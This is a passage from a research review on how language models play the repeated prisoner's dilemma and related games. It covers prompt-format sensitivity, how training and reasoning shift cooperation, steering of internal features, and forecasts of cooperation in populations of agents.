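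The next table gives Han and colleagues' results. The persona effect is the cooperation rate under "You are cooperative" minus the rate under "You are selfish", in percentage points. At the two smallest scales, no penalty is greater than 1.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales | Persona effect, two smallest scales | Persona effect, other scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
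| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok looked like a defector or a strong cooperator depending on the units. The models also moved in different directions, so the average across all five varied by only 15 points, although three of the models individually varied by more than that. With small penalties, every model cooperated more when it was told to be selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale.

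Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how models represent fractions and differences in the companies' training. Two simple misreadings could also reverse the persona effect. First, a model might treat the penalties as rewards. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the moves swapped. The move that Han and colleagues count as cooperation would then earn 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0, so a selfish player would choose it. Second, a model might take a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police. Neither misreading explains why the scale matters, but both are easy to test by stating the payoffs as rewards and dropping the interrogation.

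The language results have a related flaw. Native speakers had edited the translations for Buscemi and colleagues, but the Arabic and Chinese versions still describe the payoffs as penalties and then tell the model to maximize its reward. Han and colleagues kept the wording for comparability and treat the five languages as five different prompts. Each model's sensitivity to scale varied between languages by a factor of about two, and four of the five models were most sensitive in English. Because the wording also differs, these results don't show that language or culture caused the variation. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the persona reversal is strongest in Arabic and Chinese, as the first misreading would predict.

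Han and colleagues also report that the models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. Pooling personas can create this pattern. Suppose a model always cooperates under one persona and always defects under the other. In the pooled data, each of its moves matches its own last move, even though it ignores what either player did. Han and colleagues' cells combine the personas, and Qwen's persona effects are large enough for this to matter. Estimating the response to the last moves separately for each persona would remove the problem.

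### The same persona in a different format

Ye and colleagues changed even less in an audit published in May 2026. They told models to be strategic and maximize their payoff, and wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list or as a table of labels and values. Each version played 30 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself and 30 against each of four scripted partners. Their October 2026 follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), analyzes how such changes grow or shrink when models interact. The table gives the size of the change in cooperation in percentage points, with the figures for scripted partners averaged over all four.

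| Model | Prose to list, against a copy | Prose to list, scripted partners | Prose to table, against a copy | Prose to table, scripted partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 31.5 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7 | 7.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and 23% with the list. The standard deviation across the three formats is about 43 points, twice the figure assumed in the calculation above, so even ten wordings would leave a standard error of about 14 points. An experimenter who tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 might have concluded that format hardly matters.

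Self-play can also hide the effect of a prompt change. Switching the prompt from prose to a table barely changed cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2, but it changed the model's cooperation with scripted partners by 58.9 points on average. The October study emphasizes that interaction amplified the effect of switching from prose to a list in three of the four models. But interaction reduced the effect of switching from prose to a table in GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

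A fixed rule alone can produce amplification. Suppose a new format makes a tit-for-tat player open with a defection and changes nothing else. Over ten rounds, its cooperation falls by 10 points against a partner that always cooperates, always defects or plays at random, and by 50 points against a scripted tit-for-tat player, for an average of 20 points across the four partners. Against a copy of itself, both players defect in every round, and cooperation falls by 100 points.

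The two settings also seem to have differed in more than the partner. In the May audit, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with prose against a partner who always cooperates. That is the full difference between always defecting and always cooperating, so the model with the table must have defected from round one. Yet in the October results, two copies with the same table cooperated in about 97% of rounds. A model knows nothing about its partner's play before round one, so something else in the prompt probably differed. In the memory tests, for example, the history labels a scripted partner "Opponent" and a second model "Other agent".

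Ye and colleagues also varied the description of the game and the format of the history. Calling the moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by 19.3 points. Cooperation with the standard description was therefore at most 80.7%, although the same prose persona had produced 98.2% in the format test. Presenting the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points. The largest change for any model was 13.8 points, for Gemini, and it was not statistically significant. These models seem less sensitive to the format of the history than to the description of the player.

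Ye and colleagues tested whether such changes spread through a larger group by simulating a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation and rewriting their personas from bullets to prose. Agents running on GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, in 99.7% of matched decisions, but chose the same agent to respond to in only 55.1%. The 55.1% figure counts decisions with no target as disagreements, so it overstates the change. Still, by round 15 the agents were interacting noticeably less with others who shared their opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a newer DeepSeek model showed no significant difference on the same measure.

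### When a model recognizes the game

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, including accounts of which strategies win tournaments. A model that recognizes the game may use the strategies recommended in that writing, and may play differently in a real conflict that isn't labeled as a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers usually address this by giving the moves neutral names. The names can have a large effect, as "Circle" and "Square" did in the study by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos.

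Even with neutral labels, a model can recognize a game from its payoffs or story. Pal and colleagues kept the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, which appear in many descriptions of Axelrod's tournaments. Han and colleagues used "Option A" and "Option B" but kept the interrogation story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name. The study of the machine penalty also reworded the rules to reduce the influence of memorized text. This makes the game harder to recognize, though the payoffs can still reveal it.

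Pal and colleagues' results offer a small hint that familiarity matters. When the models were given one round of history, all five produced strategies that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves and that no opponent could profitably exploit in an endless game. With two rounds, only Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did. Pal and colleagues point out that researchers have written much less about strategies with a two-round memory. But a longer history is also harder to reason about, so recognition may not explain the difference.

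An experimenter can test for recognition more directly with payoffs that look familiar but create different incentives. If a player gets 5 for CC, 1 for CD, 3 for DC and 0 for DD, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. A model that still punishes defections as it would in a prisoner's dilemma is probably following a remembered script, or else it is accepting a lower payoff in order to punish. The opposite test keeps the incentives and disguises the numbers. For example, multiplying the standard payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 by 3 and adding 4 gives 13, 4, 19 and 7. Because models also react to the size of the numbers, the experimenter should use several such sets. The experimenter can also ask the model in a separate conversation whether it recognizes each version, then check whether it plays differently in the ones it recognizes.

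### When to call a tendency stable

No model plays the same way under every prompt, and one that ignored its instructions would be of little use. Ye and colleagues therefore distinguish prompt changes that are relevant to a claim from irrelevant ones. A goal such as "exploit the other agent" is relevant to whether a model cooperates, so its effect only limits where the claim applies. Bullet points, move labels and payoff units are irrelevant, so a large effect from changing any of them counts against the claim.

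A tendency is stable if irrelevant changes rarely reverse it or greatly alter its size. For example, a model might respond to its partner's last move with an average coefficient c of 4. If c varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 95% of wordings will give a value between 3 and 5, and the claim that the model responds to its partner is safe. If the standard deviation is 3, roughly one wording in eleven will reverse the response. The experimenter should estimate this spread with scripted partners, since self-play can exaggerate or hide the effect of a prompt. Personas should also move the coefficients in the direction their meaning suggests. When a "selfish" persona raises cooperation, as it did for Qwen, the experimenter has to rule out that the model misunderstood the game before describing its disposition.

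Continuing mutual cooperation comes closest to meeting this standard. Pal and colleagues tested five models on 15 versions of a prompt that set no competitive or altruistic goal. After a round of mutual cooperation, the models almost always cooperated again, except mainly when cooperating meant giving up a lot of points or the game was likely to end soon. However, all 15 versions shared most of their wording and the same two letters, and three of the models stopped cooperating this consistently when the prompt included a sentence about maximizing points. The evidence therefore shows that these models tend to continue mutual cooperation under this kind of neutral prompt, but not that they are cooperative in general.

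## Tracing a tendency to training and to the model's internal workings

A tendency that persists when the wording and partner change belongs to the model, but its persistence doesn't show how the model acquired it. For example, a model that had learned to prefer the first option in a list would cooperate steadily in any experiment that lists cooperation first, even if nothing in its training concerned cooperation. Because training sets all of a model's weights, it causes everything the model does in a loose sense, so it is more useful to ask whether a particular part of training made the model more cooperative than it would otherwise have been.

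Researchers have used four kinds of comparison to look for causes.

| Comparison | What differs | What a difference in play can show |
|---|---|---|
| Two released models | Data, size, training method and often default settings | That the models differ, but not why |
| Two checkpoints (saved versions) of one model | One stage of training | That the stage changed the tendency |
| One starting model trained in two ways | One feature of the training | That this feature caused the difference |
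| One model and prompt, with its internal activity altered | The activity | That the activity can control the move, but not which training produced it |

To attribute a tendency to one part of training, an experimenter must compare models that differ only in that part, using the same prompts and scripted partners. Chance also affects training, through the starting weights and data order, so the difference in behavior should reappear in several training runs.

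### Changes between generations

Affonso found that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. For Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Because these shifts are so large, results for one version do not reliably predict how the next will behave.

Part of the fall in cooperation across OpenAI's models probably comes from size, because the series ends with a smaller type of model than it starts with. Within the GPT-4.1 generation, the Mini model cooperated in 38.5% of rounds and the Nano model in 15.1%. But cooperation also fell steeply between generations of the same type, about eightfold among the Mini models and tenfold among the Nano models.

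The remaining decline has many possible causes. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models, unlike GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, to reason before they answer, and a new generation usually brings new data and training methods too. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models behave more alike than other companies' because of constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles, but he acknowledges that observational data can't identify the cause. A direct test would be to train one copy of a base model with constitutional AI and another copy with a different method.

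### Before and after post-training

Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, which allows a much closer comparison. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the base, fine-tuned and aligned checkpoints of seven such model families, including OLMo 3 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B and a Llama 3.1 8B model with Tülu 3 training. The base model has only learned to predict text. The fine-tuned model has also learned from example answers, and the aligned model has had further training on preferences or rewards.

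Copies of each checkpoint played 200-round games against each other. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and showed up to the last two or the last 40 rounds. The table gives average cooperation, in percent, with 40 rounds visible. In each cell, the first number is for the payoffs most favorable to cooperation and the second for the least favorable.

| Game | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
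|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 59.8, 57.2 | 43.2, 33.7 | 42.2, 31.4 |
| Shared resource | 68.0, 65.6 | 31.4, 27.1 | 23.6, 19.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with three players | 54.3, 54.3 | 15.9, 13.4 | 11.7, 8.7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one volunteer is enough) | 80.6, 70.2 | 51.9, 42.3 | 46.0, 33.8 |
| Joint project with a minimum number of contributors | 87.2, 87.3 | 80.8, 75.0 | 85.2, 76.4 |

In these model families, later training lowered cooperation, mostly during fine-tuning on examples. This goes against the common assumption that training on human feedback makes language models cooperative.

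It is less clear that the base models had a cooperative tendency to lose. In the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated about 54% of the time whatever the payoffs, which is close to chance, though this average over seven model families could hide large differences between them. Later training may have reduced cooperation in this game partly by making the models respond to the game at all. This explanation fits the volunteer's dilemma less well, because the base models cooperated far more than half of the time there and did respond to the cost.

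Showing models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered average cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the fine-tuned models and 11 in the aligned ones. Liu and colleagues call this decline the memory curse. It could result from a fixed rule, such as defecting whenever the visible record includes a defection by the partner. If the partner defects by mistake in 2% of rounds, a player following this rule sees at least one defection 4% of the time with two rounds visible and 55% with 40. Both players in a game were the same checkpoint, so models from different training stages also faced different partners and histories. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the checkpoints identical records, and found that their choices depended on whether the instructions described a final round or possible future play.

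The comparison supports a causal claim about stages of training, at least for models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but it doesn't show what within a stage caused the effect. Fine-tuning might teach a model to calculate payoffs, to imitate game-theory answers or to follow the format of the prompt.

### Reasoning and cooperation

Training models to reason at length is another possible source of a tendency. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested the effect of reasoning within a single model, GPT-4o. The model played a one-round public goods game with three other players, in which the group's contributions were doubled and shared equally. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly and in 33 when it first wrote 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7%.

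Because the weights were the same throughout, the procedure must have caused the change. But it may have given the model a goal as well as prompting more thought. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Asking the model to answer again might also suggest that its first answer was wrong. A control could ask for a second answer without mentioning reflection.

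Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single round.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
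| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96 | 93 |

Every reasoning version cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly cooperated even with it. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, since extended thinking is a setting of the same model. Its effect was one of the smallest. Affonso's data include two more models tested with and without thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of rounds without thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5% without and 26.5% with. GPT-4o and o1 came out seven months apart, and Li and Shirado had to assume they shared the same foundations.

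The order of the options is another problem, because cooperation was always Option A. Punishment was also Option A in two other games that Li and Shirado ran. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 decisions across the four games, so its apparent cooperation might be a preference for that option. Affonso randomized the labels and their order in repeated games, and the same model cooperated only 8.3% of the time. However, it gave away almost half of its points when asked to name an amount, so some of its generosity may be real.

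In repeated public goods games, GPT-4o started at about 95% cooperation and o1 at about 20%, but in mixed groups the gap narrowed over ten rounds as GPT-4o's rate fell and o1's rose. The single-round results are therefore a better guide to these models' first moves than to how they respond to a group.

By 2026, Tewolde and colleagues had found that Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected in single-round games, even when it had to answer without reasoning. Qwen3-30B also almost always defected, and although it isn't a reasoning model, it did reason step by step in response to the prompt. The researchers speculate that developers train all modern models on text from earlier reasoning models. If so, a model could have learned to reach the same conclusions without writing out the reasoning.

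The prompts are another possible explanation, because CoopEval told models to maximize their points, while Li and Shirado set no goal. Even GPT-4o cooperated far less in CoopEval's single-round games than with Li and Shirado's direct prompts, so instructions and step-by-step reasoning can together produce a large drop in cooperation without new training. To test the speculation about training data, an experimenter could fine-tune one copy of a base model on answers with their reasoning and another copy on the same answers without it, then ask both to choose moves without explanation.

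### Training against varied partners

Weis and colleagues changed the training. Their agents were small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, far simpler than chat models. The payoffs were 1 for CC, −1 for CD, 2 for DC and 0 for DD.

During training, an agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-1 player with random probabilities, with no label to show which kind of partner it had. One of the two training methods they used works by prediction. The network learns to predict the moves and rewards in a game, then uses its own predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible move. It chooses a move a, given the history x, with a probability proportional to

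p(a | x) · exp(β · Q(x, a))

where p is the probability the network already gives the move, Q is the average number of points it earns in the simulations, and β sets how much those points count. Weis and colleagues then trained the network again on the games played this way and repeated the cycle 30 times. The other method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, makes a move more likely if it earned more than expected.

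Under both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps to find out why.

1. They trained an agent only against random memory-1 players, and it learned to find the best response within a game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it, which learned extortion: rewarding the partner for cooperating while keeping the larger share of the points.
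3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation, first within a game and then, as the weights changed, from one game to the next.
4. In the mixed population, all of this happened together. Games against random players kept the agents adaptable, which left them open to pressure from other learners.

Extortion works only on a partner that adapts. Suppose an extorter cooperates two-thirds of the time with a partner that always cooperates, but always defects against one that always defects. The partner earns 1/3 of a point a round by cooperating and nothing by defecting. A partner that adapts to raise its payoff will therefore cooperate, and the extorter will earn 4/3 of a point a round. An unconditional defector wouldn't respond to this pressure. When both players try to extort and both adapt, each has a reason to yield.

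Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the setup. In one version, they told the agents at the start of each game whether the partner was another learner or a memory-1 player, and gave them the memory-1 player's five probabilities. In another, the agents trained only against other learners. Both versions ended in mutual defection. This is strong evidence that the training population caused the cooperation, since the payoffs were the same and the results held across ten random starts.

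The ablations provide less evidence about which consequence of that population mattered, because labeling the partner removed two at once. The agent no longer had to infer its partner's type, and it no longer had to begin every game in the same way. An agent that knows it faces a learner can keep a separate strategy for learners, so its games against memory-1 players no longer affect how it treats learners. When two extortionate agents trained against each other with the reinforcement-learning method, some runs reached cooperation but later collapsed into defection.

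The experiment also shows that training can produce a disposition to adapt to partners. The agent from the first step had the same habit in every game of working out who its partner was and responding accordingly, and this habit made its moves differ between partners. Evidence that a model adapts therefore doesn't count against training as the source of that behavior.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment closer to the systems people use, in which agents were trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways. Across eight training runs, agents trained with a method called Advantage Alignment mostly cooperated with copies of themselves and with an unconditional cooperator but defected against an unconditional defector. In another game, training on the two players' summed rewards produced cooperative agents, whereas agents trained on their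 own rewards tried to exploit others. All the agents started from the same model, so the differences came from the additional training. The Advantage Alignment agents may have acquired a fixed reaction rule rather than an ability to learn about partners, since tit-for-tat would treat the same partners in much the same way. The experiment also does not show that commercial models acquired their tendencies this way.

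### A signal for cooperation inside Llama

A researcher can also keep the prompt fixed and examine or change what happens between input and answer. A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens shows which word the model would choose if it stopped after a given layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, whose three larger models cooperated with each other but not with Llama-3-8B, used the logit lens in April 2026 to study how models reach a decision in the prisoner's dilemma.

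In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the readings favored defection through layer 23. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% at layer 30 and fell to 39% at the last layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise an override because it displaces defection, the Nash equilibrium of a single round (where each player's move is the best reply to the other's). In Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the probability rose similarly to 97%, but was 82% and 59%, respectively, at the last layer.

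Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results contradict their argument that the size of the final fall matches how the three models behave when they reason step by step. Llama-3-70B had the highest final reading for cooperation, but its distance from mutual defection was 0.00 when it reasoned step by step. In one passage they describe this as full cooperation, although full cooperation is 2 on their scale.

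The intervention is better evidence because it shows that Llama-3-8B's internal activity can control whether it cooperates. At layer 22, the researchers fixed how strongly the model's activations pointed in a direction associated with cooperation. As they raised this value from −30 to +30 without changing the prompt, the probability of cooperation rose steadily from 0% to 92.5%, and the model still wrote fluent text.

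The model may not normally decide this way. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extracted the direction again from three new sets of prompts, the results were nearly identical to one another but almost unrelated to the original. Fixing the activity along a new direction hardly affected the choice. They also switched off the five attention heads (components that pick out earlier parts of the text) that focused most on the partner's moves, which changed the probability of cooperation by only about 4 percentage points. They call the mechanism a "circuit", which suggests a set of identified parts, but they haven't found those parts.

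The signal also depends on wording. The late rise disappeared when the moves were called "Circle" and "Square". When the prompt kept "Cooperate" and "Defect" but presented the game as a neutral task, Llama-3-8B's cooperation went from 2% to 100% at temperature 0, while the pattern across its layers stayed the same, so the pattern can't explain that change in behavior. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the override, rather than a lack of competence, keeps larger models from equilibrium play. But in 48 random games with neutral labels, where there was no override, the best model came close to an equilibrium in only 42%.

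Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also compared Llama-3-8B with its base version. In the base model, the probability of cooperation rose to about 99% and stayed high through the last layer. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that later training reduces cooperation, and suggests that the association between this kind of prompt and cooperation comes from pretraining. However, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared only one pair of models, and the readings came from older prompts that they later replaced in their main analysis.

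The main readings cover only histories in which both players had always defected, so they describe just one of the five probabilities in a memory-1 strategy, the probability of cooperating after mutual defection (DD). Repeating the intervention after each possible outcome would show whether the direction raises cooperation in general or changes how the model responds to its partner.

### Steering features with a meaning

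The direction in Llama-3-8B has no clear meaning beyond its effect. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable idea. Adding a feature to the activity or subtracting it is called steering. He gave the models all 64 possible three-round histories and measured their choice in round four, so steering couldn't change the earlier rounds.

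| Model and feature | Defection with the feature subtracted | Defection with the feature added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, "sacrifice" | 69% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B, "good faith or bad faith" | 75% | 47% |
| Gemma 2B, "trust" | 50% | 47% |

Chojnacki reports that the good-faith feature lowers defection by 28 percentage points, but this is the difference between the defection rates with the feature added and with it subtracted. Adding the feature lowered Llama 3's defection rate by about 23 points from its unsteered rate of about 70%.

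These interventions changed the models' choices, but the features' names are weak evidence about why. Chojnacki tested 2,339 features in Gemma 2B, so some with large effects are likely to have names that suit the game by chance. The "trust" feature had almost no effect, though its name fits at least as well as "sacrifice" does. In the game, "green" meant cooperation and "blue" meant defection. Subtracting a feature for "environment" greatly increased defection, perhaps because it made the word "green" less likely. Swapping the two colors would show whether a feature affects cooperation or only the word used for it.

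The 64 histories would also be a good way to test how steering changes a reaction rule. They include groups of 16 that end in the same outcome, so an experimenter could check whether steering a feature shifts cooperation equally after every outcome, strengthens the response to the last outcome, or changes how much the earlier rounds matter.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered models along directions for altruism, forgiveness and expectations of others. Steering changed both the models' choices and the reasons they gave, but the two sometimes diverged, so a more generous explanation doesn't prove a more generous strategy. The directions for a model's own behavior and for its expectations of others were partly distinct, so experimenters can test whether a belief about the partner causes a move. The belief readings from reasoning models could only suggest that it does.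 An experimenter could raise a model's expectation that its partner will retaliate, without changing its altruism, and check whether it stops exploiting an unconditional cooperator.

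## Predicting how populations of agents will behave

A company whose purchasing agent deals with hundreds of other agents can't test every encounter in advance. It has to predict most of them from a smaller set of tests, and which tests it needs depends on how the models choose their moves.

If every model cooperates at a fixed rate whatever its partner does, the mix of models is enough. Writing share(i) for the fraction of agents that run model i,

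population rate = Σ over i of share(i) · rate(i)

If the models follow fixed reaction rules, each model's rate depends on its partner, and with random pairing the sum runs over pairs:

population rate = Σ over i and j of share(i) · share(j) · rate(i, j)

Once we measure two agents' rules, we can calculate how a game between them will go, without playing all of these pairings. Both formulas can be wrong if agents adapt to their partners. An adaptive agent's moves may depend on whom it met earlier, how much it remembers and whether its partner is trying to influence it, so testing two agents in isolation may not predict what they do in a population.

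### A forecast from two response rates

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner defected, according to Affonso. Suppose two copies follow these rates and each opens with cooperation 99% of the time. If x(t) is the chance that a copy cooperates in round t, then

x(t+1) = 0.928 · x(t) + 0.045 · (1 − x(t)) = 0.045 + 0.883 · x(t)

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Long run |
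|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cooperating | 99% | 92% | 86% | 75% | 58% | 38% |

Cooperation averages about 75% over the first ten rounds. It declines because each copy has a 7% chance of defecting after its partner cooperates, and the other copy nearly always defects in response. The long-run cooperation rate is the value at which x stops changing, 0.045 / (1 − 0.883), or about 38%.

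With a different partner, the calculation needs one equation for each player. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2.1% of rounds after its partner cooperated and 1.0% after its partner defected. Claude's cooperation rate against GPT-5 Nano settles near 5%, but it averages 15% over ten rounds, mostly because of the first move.

The next table applies these results to a large population of the two models, paired at random for ten-round games. The forecast from averages uses the overall cooperation rates Affonso reports, 71.5% and 1.5%.

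| Share of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 | Forecast from averages | Forecast from response rates |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 51% |
| 50% | 37% | 23% |
| 20% | 16% | 6% |

If the response rates are right, the forecast from averages is too high, because Claude's 71.5% comes from games with partners who cooperated in about 72% of rounds. The two methods give similar predictions for Claude playing a copy of itself (71.5% and 75%), so ten-round self-play would be a poor way to choose between them.

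### How the forecast could miss

The calculation for two copies makes several assumptions:

- Claude's response depends only on the partner's last move, and not on its own.
- The response is the same in every round, although the models knew that the game would end after round ten.
- One pair of rates describes all ten cooperation games, which include public goods games and a shared resource as well as prisoner's dilemmas.
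- Claude responds to a copy of itself as it does to a script, which the study didn't test.

Claude's reported 56.9% in round ten is close to the calculated 58%, but only by coincidence, since it comes from games with scripted partners.

Even if all the assumptions hold, sampling error makes the long-run forecast uncertain. The 95% intervals run from about 90% to 95% for the first rate and 2% to 9% for the second. Long-run cooperation would be 17% if both rates were at the lower ends of their intervals and 64% if both were at the upper ends. The ten-round average varies less, from 66% to 84%.

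One result hints that pooled rates may mispredict behavior against a script that always cooperates. A player with Claude's rates should cooperate with it in about 93% of rounds, but Affonso reports that Anthropic's frontier models cooperated in 100% of rounds in the canonical prisoner's dilemma. This is weak evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, because it played only one game per script. A player with a 92.8% cooperation rate would cooperate nine times in a row in about half of such games. But if all four models followed their own pooled rates, the chance that they would all cooperate in every round would be only about 3%.

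A simple explanation is that the pooled rate mixes two situations. Suppose Claude always cooperates after mutual cooperation (CC), but only half the time after it defected and its partner cooperated (DC). If DC makes up 14% of the rounds in which the partner cooperated, the pooled rate is 93%. Two copies that open with cooperation would then cooperate forever, whereas under the pooled rates their cooperation would fall to 58% by round ten. A few self-play games could distinguish these possibilities. Under the pooled rates, about a quarter of ten-round games would contain no defection, so five such games in a row would have a probability of about one in a thousand.

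When a forecast fails on new games, the experimenter should first re-estimate the rule from the original data, with a separate probability for each of the four outcomes in each game. If the new rule predicts the new games, the old one was poorly measured. An adaptive player's responses to the same last outcome would instead drift away from the forecast as it saw more of its partner. Matched histories could then help rule out a fixed rule with a longer memory.

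### When successful agents spread

The mix of agents also changes over time, because people replace agents that do badly. Replicator dynamics is a simple model of this process. Types that earn more than average gain a larger share of the population, while each type keeps playing exactly as before. Tewolde and colleagues used a version with discrete steps:

new share(i) = share(i) · exp(0.1 · payoff(i)) / Σ over j of share(j) · exp(0.1 · payoff(j))

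Here payoff(i) is what type i earns on average against the current mix of types. A type that makes up 30% of the population also makes up 30% of everyone's partners, so each change in the shares changes the payoffs in the next step.

A population might start with equal numbers of tit-for-tat players, unconditional defectors and unconditional cooperators, who play ten-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The defectors earn the most at first, 2.47 points a round compared with 2.3 for tit-for-tat and 2 for the cooperators, and their share rises from a third to about 40%. But as the cooperators they exploit become rarer, tit-for-tat overtakes them. The defectors die out, leaving about five tit-for-tat players for every cooperator. Tit-for-tat's cooperation rate rises from 70% to 100%, although its rule never changes.

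Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of selection from an equal mix of their six models, using payoffs from three plays of every match-up. When models played repeatedly with the same partner, the average payoff rose from 0.587 to 0.992, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The rise was largest in the public goods game, from 0.33 to 0.99. In single-round games, selection lowered the average from 0.072 to 0.021 because it removed the few models that still cooperated.

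The final level of cooperation seems robust. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff ended between 1.977 and 1.999 out of 2 for all five combinations of history length and continuation probability. Predictions of which model will win are much less reliable. Many of the measured payoffs had standard errors of at least 0.05 points per game, and an advantage of 0.05 points, kept up for 1,000 steps, multiplies a type's share relative to a rival by e^5, or about 148.

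A model's payoff rank in the initial mix can also be a poor predictor of its final rank. In a version of the public goods game where players could agree on binding payments, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest.

### Strategies written in advance

Populations of agents that follow fixed rules are easiest to predict when the agents are programs. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each model and prompt style, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then had GPT-4o turn them into Python. For each 1,000-round match, a player used a strategy drawn at random from the 25 that matched its assigned attitude.

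Twelve such players then went through a Moran process, a model of selection in small populations. Everyone plays everyone else, one player is chosen to be copied, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a random player. This repeats until all twelve have the same attitude.

With GPT-4o's strategies and the simplest prompt, 14% of 100 runs ended with only aggressive players when the three attitudes started with equal numbers of players, compared with 66% when eight of the twelve players started as aggressive. The average points per round explain the difference.

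| Partner | Points for an aggressive player | Points for a cooperative player | Points for a neutral player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

In the equal mix, an aggressive player's payoffs against its eleven opponents add up to 22.8, while a cooperative player's add up to 27.2 and a neutral player's to 27.1. When eight of the twelve players are aggressive, all three totals are 21.4, so selection favors no type at the start. The chance that aggression takes over should then be close to its initial share of 67%, and Willis and colleagues found almost that. The pairwise table was enough to predict the population because programs don't change between matches.

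Whether a model is safe or dangerous for a population therefore depends on the mix of players it joins. The same aggressive strategies decline when they make up a third of the players but not when they make up two-thirds. The prompt and the environment also matter. Willis and colleagues added a 10% chance that each move would be replaced by its opposite. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had criticized and rewritten its own strategies, this noise raised the share of aggressive outcomes from 16% to 37% in populations that started with an equal mix. The researchers suggest that noise can hide aggression, since a partner can't tell a deliberate defection from a mistake.

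### Tournaments with live models

Language models chose every move themselves in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Most of the seven tournaments started with 24 agents, two for each of ten classic strategies and two for each of two language models. The prompt gave the probability that the match would end after each round. After all pairs had played, a strategy's number of agents was multiplied by

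(its average score per move / the mean score of all strategies)²

and rounded to a whole number. This happened four times in each tournament.

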